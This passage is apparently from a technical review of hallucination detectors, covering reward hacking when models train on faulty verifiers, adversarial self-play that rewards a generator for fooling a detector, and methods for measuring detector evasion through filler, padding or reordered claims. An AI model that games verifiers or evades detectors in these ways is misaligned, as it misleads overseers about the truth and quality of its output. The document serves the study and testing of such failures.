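Every detector makes mistakes, but training a model on its scores may not make those mistakes more common. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In one, training still works when the verifier is wrong up to 20% of the time, and any hacking comes from habits the model already had. In the other, training amplifies even rare hacking.

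The paper's experiments help reconcile them. Hacking increased when the same shortcut worked on more of the prompts, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. If a detector wrongly accepts one odd claim about one person, the model gains little by learning it, but a filler phrase that raises the score of any summary gets reinforced on every prompt.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the amplification directly. Models trained on medical and science questions while a verifier checked their answers against lists of criteria, and a panel of stronger models then judged the same answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier on medical questions, the rate of wrongly awarded credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

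GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's 76% to 82% of the time before training, and GPT-OSS-120B's matched 92% of the time. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of the run, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200. A more accurate detector therefore seems to be a better reward, though the panel's verdicts may also contain errors.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids that problem by having a model explain the decisions of executable policy rules, a task that a program can check exactly. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on deliberately faulty verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output. Training on one of the faulty verifiers produced a lower true reward than training on the exact verifier in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. This evidence is cleaner than any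 factuality experiment can provide, but the task is much narrower than writing a biography.

### Rewarding a model for fooling the detector

In *Hallucination Self-Play* (July 2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues train a generator to fool a detector, then train the detector on the results. Both start as copies of the same small language model. The generator receives a question and some documents and writes a plausible wrong answer. The detector lists any parts of an answer that the documents don't support, and the answer counts as flagged if the detector lists at least one.

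The generator trains first, while the detector stays fixed. The detector checks each answer ten times with random sampling, so its verdicts can vary. If r is the share of checks that catch the hallucination, then

reward = 1 − r if r is above zero, and 0 if r is zero

An answer that the detector catches 2 times out of 10 earns 0.8, and one that it catches 9 times out of 10 earns 0.1. An answer that it never catches earns 0, because it may not be a hallucination, and Yang and colleagues want hard examples that the detector can still learn from.

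The easiest way for the generator to get past the detector is to write a correct answer, which the detector rightly doesn't flag. Yang and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the text lacks the known correct answer, or if it contains a name or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the documents. They check for the correct answer with string matching and a language model that looks for other names for the same thing.

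These conditions led the generator to take another shortcut by refusing or giving evasive answers, which contain neither a correct answer nor a false claim. For example, asked when a chemist died, it might say only that he was active in the nineteenth century. Yang and colleagues gave such answers a reward of −1.

Once the generator has trained, it writes new hallucinations for the detector's training set. Yang and colleagues keep those that earn a positive reward and mix them with faithful answers that the original model wrote from the documents. The detector gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. In the next round, the generator trains against the improved detector.

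### What happened without the checks

Yang and colleagues removed the checks one at a time and examined 500 outputs from each version of the generator. They read ten per version to count how many were really hallucinated.

| Version | Really hallucinated | Average reward | Outputs with positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 9 of 10 | 0.288 | 91 of 500 |
| No penalty for evasive answers | 7 of 10 | 0.333 | 277 of 500 |
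| No hallucination conditions | 0 of 10 | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 1.000 | 500 of 500 |

Without the two conditions, the generator wrote faithful answers and received the full reward every time. Training the detector on these answers would have taught it to flag correct text. The generator's score looked like perfect evasion, but the inspected sample contained no hallucinations.

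Ten outputs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. With 9 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and with 0 out of 10 it could be as high as 31%. So the two conditions clearly matter, but the difference between 9 and 7 could easily be chance. The average reward of 1.000 is also puzzling, because the published formula caps the reward at 0.9, and Yang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

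### How much the detector improved

The first test used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinations in chatbot answers, summaries and descriptions of data. The table shows the share of hallucinated texts that each detector flagged, the share of its flags that were correct, and F1, which combines the two in the same way as F1@K. All the detectors except GPT-4o are versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

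| Detector | Hallucinations flagged | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, no self-play | 63.1% | 79.6% | 70.1 |
| Reasons first, one round | 69.9% | 77.1% | 72.9 |
| Reasons first, three rounds | 72.4% | 77.2% | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o, reasons first | 83.1% | 68.3% | 74.5 |
| No reasoning, no self-play | 77.4% | 80.6% | 78.9 |
| No reasoning, one round | 80.1% | 81.0% | 80.5 |

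Over three rounds, F1 rose by 4.2 points, almost matching GPT-4o, a much larger but old model. Most of the gain came from descriptions of data, where F1 rose from 72.2 to 81.4. It rose by just 1.4 points on question answering, the only task in the self-play training. The best detector in the table first learned from human labels, without reasoning, and then gained 1.6 points from one round of self-play.

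A second test evaluated a detector based on Qwen3-4B on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets. The detector's average F1 was 82.5 before self-play, 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When Yang and colleagues kept the generator fixed, F1 rose to 83.3 after one round but fell to 73.6 after two. They conclude that the gains over several rounds come from the evolving generator, not extra training.

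That conclusion fits the results, but the gap of 10.8 points overstates the benefit. A developer with a fixed generator would notice the drop and stop after the first round, so the practical gap is 1.1 points (84.4 compared with 83.3). Yang and colleagues also give no results from repeated runs, and scores fell on some datasets. On the part of LLM-AggreFact drawn from RAGTruth, F1 fell from 93.5 to 88.1 over the two rounds of self-play.

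### A detector trained without an opponent

FaithLens, the strongest small detector in Yang and colleagues' comparison, had no adversarial training. To build it, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3.2, a large reasoning model, judge 52,000 pairs of documents and claims and explain each verdict. They discarded examples that had wrong verdicts or unhelpful explanations, or that did little to help with a varied set of other cases, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the remaining 28,000.

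FaithLens was then trained with reinforcement learning. The detector earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led an untrained Llama model to the correct verdict. An explanation could probably earn that last point by stating the verdict convincingly without giving a good reason for it. Still, human readers are a useful check on this, and they found FaithLens's explanations more helpful than GPT-4o's in 43% of 120 cases and less helpful in 13%.

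On the 11 datasets that all three share, FaithLens averaged about 86.8, GPT-5.2 about 86.4, and the self-play detector 84.4. With a twelfth dataset included, FaithLens averaged 86.4 and GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1. Unlike the self-play detector, FaithLens learned from a much stronger model, and its base model was also larger, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

Data quality mattered more than any single reward. Without the filtering, FaithLens scored 81.2, and without reinforcement learning it scored 82.6. FaithLens checked 1,200 examples for about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. The low price makes it attractive as a training reward, but Si and colleagues didn't test what a model would learn from it.

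### Whether the training transfers to other attacks

RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact mostly contain hallucinations that weren't designed to evade a detector. Higher scores on these benchmarks show that a detector catches more ordinary hallucinations, but not that it resists padding, reordered events or a new attacker, none of which Yang and colleagues tested.

The reward also leaves out some of the most important cases. If a trick fools the detector in all ten checks, the generator gets no reward and the example never enters the detector's training set. Self-play therefore corrects mistakes that the detector makes often but not always. An answer that includes the correct fact but tells the events in a misleading order would also get no reward, provided it introduces no new names, because it would meet neither condition for a hallucination. The detector would therefore not be trained on the reordered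 stories that defeat claim-by-claim checkers.

Padding may be less of a problem for this detector because it flags an answer if it finds a single unsupported part, rather than averaging over all the parts. But it could still overlook that part in a long text. The generator's instructions also forbid copying sentences from the documents, so copied sentences, one of the most effective kinds of padding, are probably rare in the training data.

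Earlier experiments suggest that training a detector on one trick helps it catch similar tricks more than different ones. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge rejected empty answers it had never seen, but training UniEval on swapped words didn't protect it from filler.

*HalluPeer* (2026) has more encouraging results, on hallucinations in scientific peer reviews. The researchers trained detectors on errors that one model had inserted and tested them on errors inserted by two others. F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on the first of three tasks and generally by less than 0.05 on the second. One detector also found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 human reviews, although it had been trained only on artificial errors. But its false-positive rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms. The three models that inserted errors followed the same instructions, and none had been trained to evade a detector,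 so these results show transfer to errors from other models but don't test transfer to a new attack.

Detectors that read a model's internal activations seem to transfer worse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends always tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another. In the related field of detecting AI-written text, *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) trains an attacker and a detector together and reports 99.5% accuracy from 32 training examples. Accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show how the detector would do against an attacker it wasn't trained with.

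A direct test would be to freeze the final self-play detector and train a new generator against it, starting from a different model. The new generator should also earn a reward for hallucinations that the detector never catches, with people checking that they are false. If it soon found many, the first round of adversarial training would have protected the detector mainly against the generator it was trained with.

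For models trained on a detector's score, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, proposes scoring the outputs twice, once with the training verifier and once with a panel not used in training. A model that has really improved should score well on both. The panel must not share the training verifier's weaknesses. FActScore, like VeriScore, gives credit for true but irrelevant claims, so it would probably have given the answer about Leon Wildes a high score. SAFE is designed to exclude such claims, so it would probably have given that answer a low F1@K because few relevant claims would remain.

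## How evasion is measured and where the measurements go wrong

An evasion rate is easy to get wrong. A rewrite can turn a false claim into a true one, in which case the detector is right to pass it. A detector that samples at random can also give different verdicts on the same unedited text. And if the true-or-false labels are wrong, even a careful test will give a misleading result.

### An evasion test, step by step

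A sound test has five steps.

1. Fix the threshold and collect false texts that the detector flags at that threshold.
2. Change each text in the way under test, for instance by adding a filler sentence.
3. Have people who can't see the scores check that each changed text is still false and still readable.
4. Score the changed texts at the same threshold.
5. Make the same change to true texts and score those too.

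Suppose the detector flags 800 false texts, and 320 of them pass after a rewrite. That looks like an evasion rate of 40%. But the checkers find that 80 of the 320 are no longer false, perhaps because the rewrite dropped a wrong date. Those 80 don't count as evasion, and they no longer belong among the false texts either:

evasion rate = (320 − 80) / (800 − 80) = 240 / 720 = 33%

With 720 texts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 37%.

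The checkers need to read all 800 texts, including the 480 that the detector still flags. If 40 of those 480 have also become true, the rate is 240 out of 680, or 35%. The count should also exclude garbled texts, because they would hardly mislead a reader.

An LLM judge could do the checking more cheaply, but, like the detector, it may label a false rewrite as true. The test would then drop a successful evasion from the count. If 50 of the 80 dropped texts were still false, the real evasion rate would be 290 out of 770, or 38%.

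Random variation raises the measured evasion rate. The test starts only with flagged texts, so any random change in a verdict makes a text pass. Scoring the 800 original texts a second time measures this effect. If 40 of them pass without any rewrite, noise alone produces an evasion rate of 5%.

The second step is different for semantic entropy, because it measures the spread of a model's answers rather than scoring a particular text. For such a detector, the researcher has to change the prompt, as Simhi and colleagues did with their two unrelated passages.

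The experiments with filler, padded biographies and MontageLie's reordered summaries reported average scores or AUCs without setting a threshold.

### Why the usual measures disagree

The fifth step matters because a change may raise the scores of all texts or only those of false ones. For example, four true texts might score 0.52, 0.56, 0.70 and 0.85, and four false ones 0.20, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the false texts and misses the fourth. The true text scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 87.5%.

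The table shows three changes that all raise the average score of the false texts by 0.12.

| Change | Evasion rate at 0.5 | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Every text gains 0.12 | 2 of 3 | 87.5% |
| Only the false texts gain 0.12 | 2 of 3 | 62.5% |
| The lowest false text gains 0.29 and the highest gains 0.19 | 0 of 3 | 81.3% |

After the first change, raising the threshold to 0.62 restores every original verdict. After the second change, a threshold high enough to catch the same three false texts would also flag two of the four true ones. The third change lowers the AUC, although no previously flagged text passes the detector.

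A researcher who reports only AUC would miss the first problem, and one who reports only the evasion rate couldn't tell it from the second. The average gain can't be used to tell any of the three problems apart.

Whether a new threshold helps in practice also depends on who adds the filler. If a trained model adds it to everything it writes, true and false summaries both score higher, and the developer can raise the threshold. If only dishonest authors add it, honest texts keep their old scores. The second row of the table then applies, even if the filler would have raised the scores of true texts just as much.

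### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, the researcher prepares one set of changed texts in advance and uses it for every detector, which makes the results easy to compare and repeat. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the detector works and looks for changes that beat it.

Suppose a developer deletes the phrase "the document discusses" before scoring. In a fixed test that uses this phrase, the evasion rate might fall from 33% to zero. An attacker who knew about the filter would use a different filler sentence, and the rate could return to 33%. The fixed test would have measured only whether the filter catches that one phrase.

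Averages over many fixed attacks can hide the same weakness. They did so for retokenisation, which stopped most attacks on LLM judges but never stopped the Combined Attack.

Researchers who run adaptive tests should also report how many attempts the attacker gets. If each rewrite of a text has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 rewrites will pass. Real rewrites aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a result based on one attempt can still seriously understate how often an attacker would succeed with many.

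The third step of the test also matters more when an attacker makes more attempts. An attacker who keeps the best-scoring version will often keep one that has become true, because correcting the error is an easy way to pass. Yang and colleagues' generator passed this way when they removed the checks on whether its answers were hallucinated.

Even an adaptive test gives only a lower limit on the evasion rate, because a better attack might succeed where the tester's attack failed. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* compares the difficulties of hallucination detection to those of testing defences against adversarial inputs. It recommends giving up on general detectors for now and working on narrow, clearly defined kinds of hallucination. That would also make adaptive testing easier, because it is much easier to search for ways around a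 detector of wrong dates than around a detector of falsehood in general.

### Labels that depend on word overlap

All of these tests require labels showing which texts are false. Researchers often label answers automatically, by measuring how many words each one shares with a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects the results by scoring six detectors on the same answers with two sets of labels. One set counted an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3. For the other, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

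The table shows AUCs for four of the detectors on Mistral-7B's answers to questions people typed into Google. EigenScore and eRank use the model's internal activations, and perplexity uses the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

| Detector | With ROUGE labels | With the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 92.5% | 67.8% |
| EigenScore | 87.3% | 66.9% |
| Perplexity | 85.2% | 58.4% |
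| Semantic entropy | 83.6% | 72.9% |

Semantic entropy moves from last of these four to first. The paper's headline figure, a 45.9% drop, comes from the perplexity result, but it divides the loss by the lower AUC. The AUC fell by 26.8 percentage points, which is 31% of its starting value. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, however, perplexity and semantic entropy both did slightly better on average with the judge's labels.

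People then labelled 200 of the answers. The judge's F1 against their labels was 83.2, and ROUGE's was 56.5. Janiak and colleagues chose the sample to include cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller. About a quarter of the answers the judge called hallucinated were correct.

Length explains much of the inflation. In one setting, every Mistral answer longer than 100 tokens fell below the ROUGE threshold, whether or not it was true. EigenScore also correlates strongly with length (0.89 for Mistral). When a detector and the labels both depend on length, they will tend to agree even if neither has much to do with truth. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the content of each answer four times, the AUC with ROUGE labels rose from 85.2% to 96.4%, although the facts were the same.

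Length carries some real information, because hallucinated answers tended to be longer. Measured against the judge's labels, with a few worked examples in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers gave an AUC of 71.3%, close to semantic entropy's 73.2%.

Many evasion tricks lengthen the text, so a test of such a trick needs to compare it with neutral padding of the same length. Researchers can also report results separately for short and long texts, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does for a detector that reads internal activations. The detector's AUC was between 95.5% and 98.0% in each of four length groups. It was 86.5% in the longest tenth of the texts, but that group had only 31 texts, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

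### Clues about where a text came from

A detector can also do well on a benchmark by recognising which task a text comes from. In RAGTruth, models hallucinate far more when they describe businesses from data than when they answer questions or summarise news. The next table shows how often Llama-2-7B hallucinated on each task, and how well ReDeEP, a detector that reads internal activations, ranked the model's answers.

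| Task | Hallucinated | ReDeEP's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of businesses | 86.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers to questions | 51.6% | 63.6% |
| News summaries | 46.0% | 57.7% |
| All three together | | 73.2% |

The combined AUC is higher than any of the three it combines. This can happen because many pairs in the combined test compare texts from different tasks. In many of these pairs, the false text is a business description and the true one isn't, so a detector gets many of them right just by giving business descriptions worse scores.

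*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports that a rule that flags every business description in RAGTruth and nothing else had an AUC of 71.2%, although it never looks at what the text claims. A detector can easily recognize these descriptions because their prompts contain JSON data. A simple classifier identified the prompts with JSON from Llama's activations without a single mistake. When the researchers trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on another question set, the AUCs were between 48% and 55%.

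The paper doesn't blame RAGTruth, whose creators reported results for each task separately. Later researchers introduced the problem by combining the tasks.

An evasion test can contain the same kind of clue. If a language model rewrites all the false texts and people wrote all the true ones, a detector could appear impossible to evade just by flagging the model's style. MontageLie has a mild version of this problem. Rewriting the true texts too, as in the fifth step, would reveal this, because the detector would flag them as well.

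### Detectors that flag everything

A detector that flags every text has an evasion rate of zero, so the evasion rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared six types of hallucination metric, using responses from 37 language models and four datasets. On two sets of dialogue responses, a word-similarity metric and UniEval's consistency scorer both marked every response as a hallucination. Most of those responses were hallucinated, so the two metrics agreed with much better detectors most of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a "mirage".

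Only GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed reasonably well with human labels across the datasets. Its F1 averaged 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one dialogue dataset but only 0.49 on another. Tested only on the first, it would have looked better than GPT-4, which scored 0.77 there.

Which language models appeared to hallucinate less also depended on the metric. Only the scores GPT-4 assigned showed a consistent effect of model size. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores on the word-similarity metric but high ones from GPT-4.

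Refusals can also inflate the count of successful evasions. If a rewrite turns a wrong answer into "I don't know", the text no longer makes a false claim, so it should not count as an evasion. But Janiak and colleagues label refusals as hallucinations, and a test that used their labels would count a refusal as a successful evasion if it passed the detector.

### Wrong labels

Labels made by people contain errors too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example pairs a document with a claim that the document may or may not support. They ran four language models on every example and kept the ones where at least one model disagreed with the label. Three LLM judges then reviewed the models' reasoning, which left 344 examples where the reasoning looked sound. Two people read each of these.

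A review found that 117 labels (6.7%) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, the claim uses "Red Devils" where the document uses "United". Readers who know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United will accept the claim, but others may not.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of nine fact-checkers. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The method may favour large models, though, because it could only find errors where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label. Any wrong label that all four accepted remains. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but the other large models may make similar mistakes.

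The errors were unevenly spread. In a set of summaries of CNN articles, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 after the review. Labelling a supported claim as unsupported is especially harmful to an evasion test, which starts from texts labelled false. If the detector also wrongly flags the claim, a rewrite that gets it past the detector only corrects the detector's mistake, but the test counts it as evasion. The checkers should therefore read the original texts as well as the rewritten ones.

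### What current benchmarks test

OpenHalDet, published in June 2026, fixes several of these problems. Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on the same labeled answers from four main models, so differences between detectors can't come from different test conditions. The answers cover 17 datasets that range from trivia to code and tool use. Li and colleagues also break the results down by task, so the shortcut in RAGTruth, one of the datasets, can't inflate a combined score across unrelated tasks.

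How well a detector works depends heavily on the task. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, a classifier that reads internal activations had an AUC of 93.2% for tool use but 66.6% for summaries. No detector exceeded 70% on summaries from any of the four main models.

The labels come from GPT-4o-mini, and Li and colleagues say these labels are not a substitute for human verdicts. Some test sets are also very small. One set of programming problems has only 33 test answers, so one detector's AUC of 52.6% on it has a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 76%.

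Li and colleagues also use the test set to choose the direction of each detector's scores. In one test on self-consistent errors, semantic entropy had an AUC of 36%, meaning it tended to rank false answers above true ones. Reversing its scores turns 36% into 64%, which makes the failure look like moderate success. This is a serious problem for studies of evasion, because a successful trick can make a detector rank false texts above true ones.

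OpenHalDet's standard procedure uses hallucinations that models produced while answering ordinary prompts, and doesn't include deliberate evasion. *RAGTruth* (2024) also collects errors made in response to ordinary prompts, which it calls "naturally generated hallucinations".

Some recent tests come closer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varies the strength of misleading correlations in what a model learns, and finds that these correlations produce confident, consistent errors that standard detectors miss. But those errors arise in training, without anyone trying to fool a detector. The errors in *HalluPeer* are deliberate, but nobody tuned them to get past a detector. Subramanian does attack LLM judges, using notes addressed to them, but the notes are fixed and don't adapt to the judge.

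A researcher could build an evasion test from OpenHalDet's stored answers by rewriting the hallucinations that a detector flags and having people check the results. This would be simplest for detectors that score only text. Detectors that use internal activations need the ones recorded when the model generated the original answer, so the researcher would have to run each rewritten answer through the model again. Even then, the activations may differ from those in normal use because the model would be processing text it didn't generate.
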